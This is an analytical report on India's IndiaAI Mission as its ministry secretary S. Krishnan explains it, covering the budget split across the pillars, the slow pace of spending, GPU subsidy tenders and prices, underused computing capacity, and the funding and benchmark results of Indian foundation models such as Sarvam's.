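# S. Krishnan on the Design and Goals of the IndiaAI Mission

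## What the IndiaAI Mission is and what Krishnan says it is for

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore, about $1.25 billion (a crore is 10 million). Its seven parts, which the government calls pillars, are computing power, models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safety. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission, and its secretary, S. Krishnan, has often explained the mission's design in public.

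A secretary is the top civil servant in an Indian ministry. Krishnan became secretary on 11 September 2023, six months before the Cabinet decision, according to his official biography, SEMICON India's *S Krishnan*; before that he was additional chief secretary in the industries department of the state of Tamil Nadu. He was still secretary on 4 December 2026, when IANS reported his call for home-grown robotics products in *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

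The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is the politician in charge and announces targets and policy. In January 2025 he told reporters that India would have several foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) within eight to ten months (Aryan, 2025, *India's foundation AI model in months*). On 8 October 2026 he promised a consultation paper on AI within a month, but *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 6 December that it was late. A chief executive handles the Mission's daily work. In April 2025 that was Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, who told Chintapali (2025), in *Building India's AI Future*, that the Mission was assessing proposals for Indian models. Krishnan ranks between the minister and the chief executive, so he explains the Mission as its senior administrator, while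 most of the deadlines come from Vaishnaw.

### The Cabinet decision and the seven pillars

The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, announced the decision the same evening in *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The government committed to partnering with private companies and deploying more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Its stated aims were Indian leadership in AI, technological self-reliance, ethical use, and benefits for every part of society. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, said the money would "catalyze India's AI ecosystem", and Krishnan later used a word close to "catalyze".

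A unit called the IndiaAI Independent Business Division carries the programme out. It sits inside Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company under the ministry.

The government took longer to publish how the outlay divides among the pillars. On 11 December 2024 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether it had set aside funds specifically for computing. The reply, MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), listed activities but gave no rupee figure. Nine days later, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gave the full split to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha.

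| Pillar | Purpose | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to at least 10,000 GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Large AI models built in India on Indian data | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups at every stage | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and teaching labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
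| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems in health, farming, government and similar fields | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform (AIKosh) | Public data in a form that AI developers can use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | |

Computing, models and start-up finance together take 82% of the money. Safety gets about a fifth of what the government reserved for overheads.

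In 2024, the Cabinet approved the Innovation Centre pillar as "a leading academic institution" that would keep research talent in India and lead the work on models. By 30 December 2025, the government was listing the pillar as "IndiaAI Foundation Models" in the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). The description no longer mentioned the institution and instead covered twelve teams, most of them companies, that the Mission had chosen from more than 500 proposals.

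### How much of the money has gone out

India's financial year runs from April to March. Each February the government publishes a budget estimate for the coming year and a revised estimate for the year about to end. It publishes the actual figure a year later. Menon (2026) took the Mission's figures from the Union Budget papers for *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a study for the Delhi institute PRS Legislative Research. A parliamentary committee supplied the revised estimate for the first year and a part-year figure for the second.

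| Financial year | Budget estimate (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | due February 2027 | |

In its first full year, the Mission spent 3.5% of that year's original budget. By December 2025, 21 months into a 60-month programme, it had spent about ₹276 crore, or 2.7% of the total outlay. To reach even the reduced estimate for 2025–26, the ministry had to spend ₹543 crore in the last three months of the year, twice what it had spent in the previous nine. If it did, and if it also spends the whole budget for 2026–27, the total in March 2027 will be roughly ₹1,820 crore, with two years left and more than four-fifths of the money unspent. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, also observed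 that the yearly budgets look low compared with the five-year promise.

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (2026), which reported to Parliament on 16 March 2026, criticised MeitY for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide the funds it sought. MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore for the Mission in 2026–27 and got half, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). Das (2026) reported in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending* that MeitY attributed its smaller budget to spending too little on the Mission and other schemes in the first two quarters of 2025–26.

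Officials told the committee that spending had been slow because setting up the institution, consulting interested parties and settling the operating guidelines all took time, and that the pace had "accelerated in recent months". The Mission's design may be another reason. It mostly subsidises people who use private companies' GPUs, which costs the treasury little until the users turn up. That would make low spending on computing a weaker sign of failure than it looks, though it doesn't explain low spending on the other pillars. Approvals continued, but they are commitments, and the money is paid out later. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives the government's count for August 2026 as 237 projects with subsidised computing and 20 model proposals chosen for support.

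### A catalyst, in Krishnan's account

Krishnan gave his interpretation of the Mission's purpose in *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally*, an interview in which Choudhury and Tripathi asked him to assess its progress for the magazine Outlook Business. The interview is undated online, but its position in the magazine's list of stories suggests it was published at about the end of January 2026. The list runs from newest to oldest, and the interview appears just above a report on the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 and below coverage of the AI summit that Delhi hosted in February 2026. The conversation itself may be some weeks older.

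Krishnan answered that the government had designed the Mission as "a catalyst to focus attention on what needs to happen" in AI, and that "in that sense, it has succeeded". This is a generous test, because attention to AI rose nearly everywhere in those two years and it is hard to say how much of the rise in India the Mission caused. A catalyst can also be small, which makes the unspent crores matter less. Chandrasekhar's remark of March 2024 shows that Krishnan did not invent the idea afterwards to excuse a slow start. But the catalyst description leaves out the countable things the Cabinet also approved, such as GPUs, models and teaching labs.

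Krishnan told Outlook Business that the Mission covered both applications and an Indian foundation model (*MeitY Secretary S Krishnan Interview*). The online version is undated, but the interview comes from the February 2025 issue, where it appeared as Thakur and Singh's *AI will Replace Certain Jobs but Also Create New Ones* (2025). Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, won approval to build such a foundation model only in April 2025, so the interview is evidence of intentions rather than progress.

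In the January 2026 interview, Krishnan named three "core infrastructure components": computing capacity; models that represent Indian languages and culture and keep the country from relying on a single foreign source; and the flexibility to build models for priority sectors such as health care and manufacturing. He called data "the next component". In February 2026, he gave a shorter list in The Hindu's *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026): "compute, datasets, and models". The shorter list is probably the better guide to his thinking, because it matches the obstacles he had described two months earlier to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He said there that electricity was less of a problem for India, which has a large grid and plenty of renewable power.

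All of this infrastructure is meant to support applications. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of an event on 8 December 2025, Krishnan argued that computing power and models make little sense until somebody uses them to build something people use, and that Indian start-ups would compete best at building such applications. Yet the budget allots 44% to computing and under 7% to applications. This is consistent with his argument if one accepts his premise that private firms will build applications once the state has made the inputs cheap.

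Gregory Allen of CSIS asked whether MeitY was the regulator of AI, its investor or its promoter. Krishnan said the ministry saw itself "primarily as a promoter" and as a facilitator that brings companies, universities and research bodies together. He contrasted this with India's older ministries, which mainly regulate a sector or run schemes for it. He granted that MeitY does some of each, and the Mission is itself a spending scheme. The ministry also administers the country's main law on digital services. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) shows that by July 2026 he was speaking of guardrails that AI platforms must follow.

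Krishnan listed three objectives for the Mission in *Reimagining Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the January 2026 issue of the magazine Indian Masterminds Spotlight. They are to bring the benefits of AI to every citizen through better public services, to raise productivity and create skilled jobs, and to give India AI capabilities of its own.

### The argument from scarcity

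Krishnan bases these objectives on an argument about development, which he made most fully to CSIS. He said AI is a "horizontal technology" that can raise productivity in every sector at once. A poor country is short of trained people, so each of them matters more. Diagnostic software lets doctors get better results for patients where there are too few doctors, and AI tools can improve what children learn where teaching is weak. He called this perhaps the one opportunity for India to "leapfrog" towards the income of an upper-middle-income country, and he wanted the same message to reach other developing countries through the February summit.

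Allen compared this to telephones, where many countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobiles. The comparison fits only partly, because a mobile phone replaces a landline, whereas the software in Krishnan's examples supports a doctor or teacher who must already be there. Such software can help scarce staff do more, but a district with no doctor gets much less from it.

Krishnan (2025) also expressed some urgency in *Shri Abhay Tripathi Memorial Lecture*, given in Delhi on 21 July 2025, saying that to be a developed country by 2047 "we must grow rich before we grow old". He thinks India has less to fear from AI than richer countries because earlier machines replaced manual labour, while AI threatens office work, which makes up a smaller share of Indian jobs. This is true of the workforce as a whole but less comforting for the software services industry. In the Hindu interview he accepted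 that some routine programming jobs would disappear, but cited a government study that found India could create many more.

In May 2026, Krishnan applied the same theme to health care, education, manufacturing and access to finance, according to Telecomlive's *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (2026). He returned to it in October at a conference in Varanasi, where he spoke about disease screening and the remote monitoring of intensive-care patients, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Can Transform Healthcare Access, Affordability And Medical Diagnostics In India* (2026).

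Krishnan's most detailed example is credit. Banks want to see a borrower's income before they lend, but poor borrowers usually have no financial records to show. Street vegetable sellers in India now take payment by phone through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a national system that moves money between bank accounts and leaves a record of each sale. A lender can use the volume of sales to estimate a seller's cash flow and judge the risk, and AI makes that analysis easier. This matters, in Krishnan's view, because small loans in India are expensive largely due to the administrative cost of making them. If he is right, cheaper assessment should make credit cheaper and more plentiful, but it will help less if lenders charge high rates mainly because they expect defaults or because collecting small debts is expensive. UPI records will also understate the income of sellers who deal mostly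 in cash.

It is unclear from Krishnan's statements how far AI credit scoring has progressed. According to the printed account of his July 2025 lecture, which is largely the host's summary, it already helps very small businesses borrow. In the CSIS transcript five months later, which records his own words, he said it "should be worked on" and that there are not many obvious immediate uses for AI on top of India's public digital systems. He gave no count of loans or defaults on either occasion. Credit scoring is also an odd example for a programme that allocates 44% of its budget to computing power, because scoring a borrower from a list of payments is ordinary statistical work that needs few GPUs. It depends instead on the payment records and the lender's access to them.

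## How the government pays for computing power

The government chose to spend the Mission's computing budget on helping customers pay for computing power from private companies, rather than on grants towards building data centres. Indian officials call such grants viability gap funding, because they cover the gap between what a private project costs and what it can earn. Krishnan told CSIS in December 2025 that the ministry had considered this funding but "felt that it would be a limiting factor". It decided to "support the demand for AI" instead, expecting companies to install GPUs once they could count on customers.

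He did not explain what the limit was, but it may be that with a construction grant, the state pays for a fixed amount of capacity before anyone knows whether researchers want it. Under a user subsidy, the state pays for the hours people use, and the company loses money on idle chips. Sunil Gupta, who runs the provider Yotta Data Services, said in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* that the government had left it to providers "to take on the investment risks".

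A year earlier, in December 2024, Krishnan had said "there is a possibility" of viability gap funding later on, depending on how much capacity companies created, according to Inc42's *Govt May Tap Into Viability Gap Funding To Create More Compute Capacity*. He described the user subsidy as the first of two models. By the time he spoke to CSIS, he was presenting the two as opposites and treated the choice as already made. In February 2026 he went further and told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that "we have underwritten the market", as Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* reported. That was too strong at the time, because an underwriter pays when buyers stay away, and the Mission did not promise to do that until its later tender terms.

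### From tender to subsidised hour

The scheme starts with a tender in which companies bid a price per GPU hour (one GPU for one hour) for each type of chip and each length of contract. The lowest bid becomes the L1 price, and other bidders can join by matching it. In its reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025) on 21 March, the government said bidders had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 prices, which averaged ₹115 per GPU hour.

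A company that agrees becomes an empanelled provider and may sell through the Mission's online portal. Empanelment lasts 36 months, with an option of 12 more, according to MeitY (2025). Providers can revise their prices every quarter, but not above the L1 price, according to the tender document quoted in Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. This protects users but is hard on providers if hardware becomes more expensive.

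Users must first meet eligibility criteria, which the IndiaAI division sets out on the portal. Researchers can qualify with an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. For start-ups, the criteria include official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in yearly revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Students, small businesses and government bodies can also apply.

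Applicants then submit a project proposal. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) explains that requests below 5,000 GPU hours get automatic approval once a month, while a committee reviews anything larger. Five thousand GPU hours, equal to eight GPUs running for 26 days, is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one.

An approved applicant receives a set number of GPUs from a named provider and a deadline to start using them. The Mission pays up to 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest. For teams building foundation models, the Mission pays the full bill, according to an unnamed person quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

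Krishnan called this a voucher approach in 2024, but users can spend the voucher only with empanelled providers and only after approval. Takshashila's proposal is closer to an ordinary voucher. Users would get credits they could spend immediately on any cloud service that meets common technical standards, and in return they would have to publish the models and datasets they produced. Takshashila argues that the present scheme replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one.

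Krishnan usually describes the beneficiaries as researchers, innovators, start-ups, small firms and students. In March 2026 government bodies were the largest group, with 78 of the 190 approved projects. Start-ups, including early-stage ones, and small businesses together had 76, and academics had 27, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). These project counts don't show who gets most of the GPU hours.

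### What an hour costs

Prices vary widely around the average. The table shows the L1 prices for a single GPU from the second round of bidding, as given in the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The last column shows the on-demand price less 40%.

| GPU | L1 price, on demand (₹ per hour) | L1 price, one-month contract (₹ per hour) | User's share, on demand (₹ per hour) |
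|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.60 | 46.80 | 34.56 |
| Nvidia L40S | 67.50 | 49.50 | 40.50 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 135.90 | 89.10 | 81.54 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153.00 | 134.10 | 91.80 |
| AMD MI325X | 169.20 | 123.30 | 101.52 |
| Nvidia B200 | 323.00 | 308.00 | 193.80 |

In July 2025 MeitY told the Lok Sabha that users paid ₹92 an hour for an H100, the chip that many developers use to train large models. This is the on-demand L1 price less 40%. The ministry also gave an average of about ₹65 an hour for all GPUs, and officials have advertised that price ever since, although renting an H100 costs over 40% more. Taking 40% off the earlier average L1 price of ₹115 would give ₹69, so either the average L1 price had dropped to about ₹108 by then, or the ministry gave cheaper chips more weight.

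In his summit speech in February 2026, Krishnan said that a GPU hour cost around $0.65 in India and $2.50 to $3 internationally. He called the Indian price "nearly one-third of the global cost" and, moments later, "roughly one-fourth". By his figures, it is 22% to 26% of the international price, so "roughly one-fourth" is the accurate description.

However, $0.65 looks like a loose conversion of ₹65. At that month's exchange rate of about ₹90 to the dollar, ₹65 is $0.72, which is 24% to 29% of his foreign price. He did not say which chip the foreign price was for. If it was the H100, the fair comparison is with that chip's subsidized price of ₹92, or $1.02, which is 34% to 41% of the foreign price. So both of his fractions are defensible, but for different chips. The subsidy accounts for much of the gap. Without it, an H100 costs ₹153, or $1.70, which is 57% to 68% of his foreign price.

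### GPUs promised and GPUs used

The Cabinet set a target of 10,000 GPUs. The first round of bidding brought offers of 18,693, and the second raised the total to 34,333 by 30 May 2025. The total was 38,231 in March 2026. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a ministry page last updated on 14 October 2026, still put it at more than 38,000. That is almost four times the target, but nearly all of the growth came in the first half of 2025.

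These GPUs are "onboarded", meaning that a provider has agreed to offer them. Some had not yet been installed when the government announced them. About 17,300 were in place in June 2025, half of the total at the time, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS had yet to deploy any, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

Use of the GPUs is harder to measure. The 237 projects with subsidised computing in August 2026 had approval for 93.18 lakh GPU hours in total, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, eight times the limit for automatic approval. If 38,000 GPUs ran nonstop for a year, they would supply about 3,329 lakh hours, so the approved total is 2.8% of one year's capacity.

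The sanctioned total evidently leaves out much of what the Mission has granted to model builders, so this figure is not a utilisation rate. Sarvam AI alone was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, according to press reports collected by veda.ng, a website that has compared the Mission's claims with its accounts. Running continuously, those chips would use about 179 lakh hours, nearly twice the sanctioned total. The reported bill of ₹246.71 crore works out at about ₹137 per chip per hour, close to the L1 price of an H100, so the grant seems to have been based on continuous use.

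The Mission's subsidy figures support the same conclusion. In May 2026 IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gave the total subsidy allocated as ₹1,325.87 crore, or 29% of the computing budget. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, that would be more than ₹1,400 an hour, several times the L1 price of any GPU in the tender. At ₹115 an hour, it would pay for about 1,150 lakh hours, even if the state covered the whole price. The Mission has thus committed far more to computing than its low cash spending suggests.

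The best evidence of how many GPUs are running is a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (4 March 2026) also put use at a fifth, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. A month earlier, Takshashila had counted 15,114 GPUs in use, with just over 300 users. That is closer to the number assigned than to the number running, so Takshashila may have been counting something else. Even by its count, about 60% of the GPUs were idle.

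Free cloud credits seem to be another obstacle, besides price. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* reported that many start-ups prefer Microsoft, Amazon or Google because their investors' funding comes bundled with credits for those clouds. Start-ups can use a GPU there for free until the credits run out, while a subsidised H100 costs ₹92 an hour.

Users also complain about the terms. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs are better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. He also wanted guarantees of reliable service, citing past downtime at AIRAWAT,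 another public AI computing facility.

*GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams* reports the opposite complaint from Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, who called a national pool of about 34,000 GPUs very small for developing cutting-edge systems. His complaint is compatible with low use, because a country can be short of large clusters while thousands of smaller machines sit idle. A team training a very large model needs thousands of the same chip in one place, but the Mission's GPUs are of many types and belong to 15 companies.

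### Buying five years in advance

On 11 July 2026 Vaishnaw assured industry leaders in Hyderabad that the government would expand computing capacity. The ministry called this "the need of the hour" in a release quoted by Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). But three months later, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

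The official said that the government had therefore accepted the industry's request to let providers sell GPU time to anyone in the world at commercial rates, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand grows. Yadav (2026) reports in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* that E2E Networks, an empanelled provider, won a three-year order from an overseas developer of foundation models in late November. Foreign sales help the providers but don't directly help the Indian users the scheme is meant to serve.

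The ministry also changed the terms for its latest round of bidding, which is to add 10,000 GPUs. A second official told Business Standard that the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reported that bidders in the fourth round had complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. The new terms address that complaint by making the state, rather than the provider, bear the loss when nobody rents the GPUs.

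If the government rented 10,000 GPUs round the clock for five years at the old average of ₹115 an hour, it would use 43.8 crore GPU hours and pay about ₹5,040 crore, before subtracting any fees from users. The whole computing pillar has ₹4,563 crore, and the Mission had already allocated more than a quarter of it by May 2026.

How much user fees would reduce the government's cost depends on demand. If users took every hour and paid 60% of the price, the net cost would fall to about ₹2,000 crore. If they took only 22% of the hours, the share in use according to IndiaAI's letter, the net cost would be about ₹4,370 crore. It would be higher if many of those users were model builders with a full subsidy.

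The price may be very different from ₹115. In February 2026 Takshashila expected the next round to consist mainly of Nvidia's B200. At the one-month price of ₹308 an hour from May 2025, 10,000 B200s for five years would cost about ₹13,500 crore, more than the entire Mission. A five-year contract should be much cheaper per hour. In the 2025 tender, a twelve-month contract for AMD's MI325X cost half the on-demand price. The government may also buy fewer hours than the maximum. But a five-year purchase made now would run until late 2031 or beyond, and the Mission's five years end in March 2029, so a later programme would have to pay for the rest.

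### The case against spending so much on computing

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, criticizes this spending in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). He starts from an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, who found that computing takes over 40% of the Mission's allocation while the other pillars get little attention. Sahdev then applies a standard test for subsidies, which is whether the same thing would happen without them. He argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year whether or not India pays, because chips get faster and software gets more efficient. A subsidy therefore buys "a few years of speed", and the chips will be outdated soon after. He would keep the subsidy but spend any additional money on data, especially on recording Indian languages, because some of that material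 will disappear if nobody collects it.

Eight months earlier, Krishnan had told CSIS that the build-out of capacity "needs to happen really quickly so that we don't fall behind". He and Sahdev agree, in effect, that the subsidy gets India computing power sooner, but they disagree about how much that matters. If Indian companies can catch up later with cheaper chips, Sahdev is right and the subsidy is mostly wasted. But a few years could matter a great deal if companies that start late lose their customers and engineers to foreign rivals. Idle GPUs don't help anyone catch up, so the low use of the existing ones weakens Krishnan's argument more than Sahdev's.

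Private companies owned the GPUs under the original scheme and bore the loss as they aged, but Sahdev writes about ageing chips as though the government had bought them. The bidders' complaints about rising costs also suggest that the price of a GPU hour doesn't always fall with the cost of a given capability. However, the five-year purchase makes Sahdev's objection stronger than it was when he published it in August 2026. If the government fixes a price now for computing in 2031, and prices fall as he expects, it will be paying well above the market price by the end. A contract that lowered the price each year, or let the government swap old chips for new ones, would remove much of this risk.

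### An Indian GPU

All of this spending goes on chips that foreign companies design. In his February 2026 speech, Krishnan called Indian AI accelerator chips a key priority. In a November interview, reported by IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026), he said that India aims to develop its own GPU in about 24 months, but acknowledged that the work would be complex. The project belongs to the planned second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, a separate programme.

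If the developers meet the target, the chip will be ready around November 2028, four months before the five-year IndiaAI Mission ends. Providers would then have to buy it in quantity, and programmers would need software that runs well on it, so the mission will almost certainly rely on foreign GPUs throughout.

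## Why India funds its own models and datasets

Most of the Mission's computing subsidy goes to a few companies that build foundation models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, 2026) presents ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals on the Mission's portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for model builders accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidies, or 83%. Government departments and public-sector companies got 12.5%, while researchers, students and fellows together got 0.8%. So although government bodies have the most projects, the computing pillar has worked mainly as a second budget for models, on top of the models pillar's own ₹1,971 crore.

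In his January 2026 interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, Krishnan gives three reasons for backing Indian models: language and culture, less dependence on any one foreign country, and the freedom to build for particular sectors.

The language argument is also about cost. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Software designed mainly for English tends to split Indian scripts into more tokens, so the same sentence costs more in Hindi. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, a Mission-backed company, has built a common alphabet that uses 350 letters to represent 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts. The company found in its research that Indian text in this alphabet needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method, according to Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026).

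Foreign companies could make similar improvements, and they have good commercial reasons to do so for Hindi or Bengali. They have much less reason to support languages with few paying users, so the case for public money is stronger there. Yet Sarvam AI's largest released model covers English and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, according to the company's documentation, *Sarvam 105B*. BharatGen, a project led by IIT Bombay, covers all 22 languages listed in the constitution, as Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage* (2026) reported.

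*IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes Shodh AI's project to build a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for research on new materials. Another team is working on medical diagnosis. Developers can often build such specialised models by adapting an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The needs of particular sectors are therefore a stronger reason for paying for specialist work than for training a large general model from scratch.

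### Why the models came after the GPUs

Krishnan said officials debated early on whether India should build a model or use open-source ones and concentrate on applications. Because of this debate, the government "intentionally launched" the models part of the Mission later. A consensus then formed that India needed to do both.

The record partly supports him. The ministry invited bids for GPUs on 16 August 2024 and asked for model proposals only on 30 January 2025. But the Cabinet's March 2024 announcement, reproduced in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, already listed investment in Indian foundation models. So the government had agreed to pay for models before the delay he describes, even if officials still had doubts.

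Krishnan also didn't mention DeepSeek. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the Chinese company released its R1 model ten days before the ministry's call. Both sides of the debate could cite R1, because Indian companies could download it for free, but its developer had also spent far less than its international rivals. Ten days is too short to design a funding programme, so the ministry had probably been preparing one already, though the release may have sped it up.

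Krishnan said an Indian model "cannot exist in isolation" and must compete worldwide on technology, usability, performance and pricing. Asked whether Indian companies could match foreign subscription prices, he replied, "We have to." This standard is stricter than his three reasons for funding Indian models require. A model that served speakers of a small language well, or kept public services running when a foreign supplier withdrew, could be worth its cost even if nobody abroad used it. But a model that can't win customers will need public money for as long as it exists.

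### Choosing and paying the model builders

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes a call for proposals open to start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs. Applicants could propose large or small language models, or large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The models had to be trained on Indian datasets. Assessors would judge the team, its technical approach and timetable, the proposed uses, compliance with data-protection law, and whether the budget made sense. The ministry accepted proposals continuously and promised to evaluate them in the order they arrived.

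Successful teams get grants and computing credits in instalments as they reach agreed milestones. The government can also invest in exchange for equity, and teams may raise private money as well. Teams keep the intellectual property, according to the parliamentary reply reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The public can still benefit directly when a company chooses to release its model openly, as Sarvam did.

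The government also expects shares in Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026), citing the Economic Times, reported on 25 June that in return for subsidised computing, Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must turn into shares. The government expected them to convert into a 1–2% stake during a $300 million funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion. That would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million.

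This can be checked against the reported computing bill of ₹246.71 crore, about $27 million at ₹90 to the dollar. If the government paid the full bill and the debentures convert at the new investors' price, it should get about 1.8%. If it paid 40%, it should get 0.7%, unless the debentures convert at a discount. The reported range therefore fits the full subsidy better, but official and company statements differ on how much model builders receive. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has spoken of a 40% discount, and a February 2026 Press Information Bureau paper mentions support for "up to 25% of compute costs".

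If paid in full on those terms, the state would recover roughly what it put in but gain little for having backed Sarvam before its valuation reached $1.5 billion. A stake this size would also give the state hardly any say in what the company sells.

### What the teams have released

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models. The proposals came from 12 developers, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The table lists the main releases through November.

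| Developer | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 30B and 105B | General text, reasoning and coding |
| BharatGen | A family of multilingual models | Text, speech and images |
| Gnani.AI | A speech-to-speech model, then the Artha suite | Voice and other business uses |
| Avataar.Ai | Varya | Video generation |
| Soket | EKA-1 | General foundation model |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and 5B | Small models |
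| Chariot | Chariot-1 | Text, and speech in English and 10 Indian languages |

Sarvam announced its two models at the Delhi summit in February 2026, about three months after Vaishnaw's deadline. In the interview published a few weeks before the summit, Krishnan had more cautiously, and correctly, forecast that an Indian model would emerge "in the near future". Officials told Business Standard in November that several companies, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, would release their models over the next 12 to 15 months, which would leave about a year before the Mission ends.

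### How the models score

On 2 April 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published independent results for Sarvam's models in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*. On its Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests, the larger model scored 18 and the smaller one 12. Sarvam's previous model, built on one from the French company Mistral, scored 8. For comparison, the best model scored 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced that version of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

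Sarvam's self-reported results look better. The table shows the independent index alongside figures from the company's model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, and includes two open-weight models of similar size, the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air and the American gpt-oss-120B. GPQA Diamond tests models on difficult science questions, SWE-bench Verified on repairing real software faults, and τ² on customer-service tasks that require tools.

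| Model | Independent index | GPQA Diamond (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | τ² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | 78.7 | 45.0 | 68.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 65.8 |

The two sets of results agree more closely than their headline numbers do. Both put Sarvam ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on tasks that require a series of actions and behind it in programming. On a hard test of command-line work, Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam 105B 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. Artificial Analysis also found that Sarvam's models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer, which lowers their score on the index but would not show up in most of the tests the company chose.

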